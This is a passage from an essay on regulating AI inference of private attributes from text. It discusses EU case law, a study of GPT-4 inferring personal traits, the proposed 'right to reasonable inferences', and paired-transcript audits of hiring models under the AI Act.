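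The main objection is that almost any text supports some inference about its writer. The comment about night shifts and pancakes suggests an occupation, a country and perhaps a state of mind. If a text is health data whenever someone could deduce something about health from it, as a literal reading of C-184/20 implies, then much of what people write is health data, and a forum would need an exception from the rules to display it. Human readers draw such inferences too, and no law can stop a recruiter from wondering whether an applicant is depressed.

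Audits of what a model can infer have the same problem. GPT-4 could infer each of the eight attributes in the 2023 Reddit study at least some of the time, so an audit of a newer general-purpose model would almost certainly find that it can too. That result would not distinguish a model that helps people write letters from one that screens tenants.

It is more practical to regulate requesting, recording or acting on an inference. In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a version of this called a "right to reasonable inferences". For high-risk inferences, a company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. Kane asks for a similar justification from anyone who uses a test score. The requirement would apply to a landlord who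 scored a forum commenter for neuroticism, but not to the forum for displaying the comment.

Rules of this kind can miss an inference that nobody writes down. A model that ranks applicants may give lower scores to people who sound depressed without producing the word "depression". Investigators with access to the system could test for this by submitting pairs of transcripts that differ only in a remark about sleeping badly and comparing the scores. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to hiring tools, European authorities will be able to request such tests.
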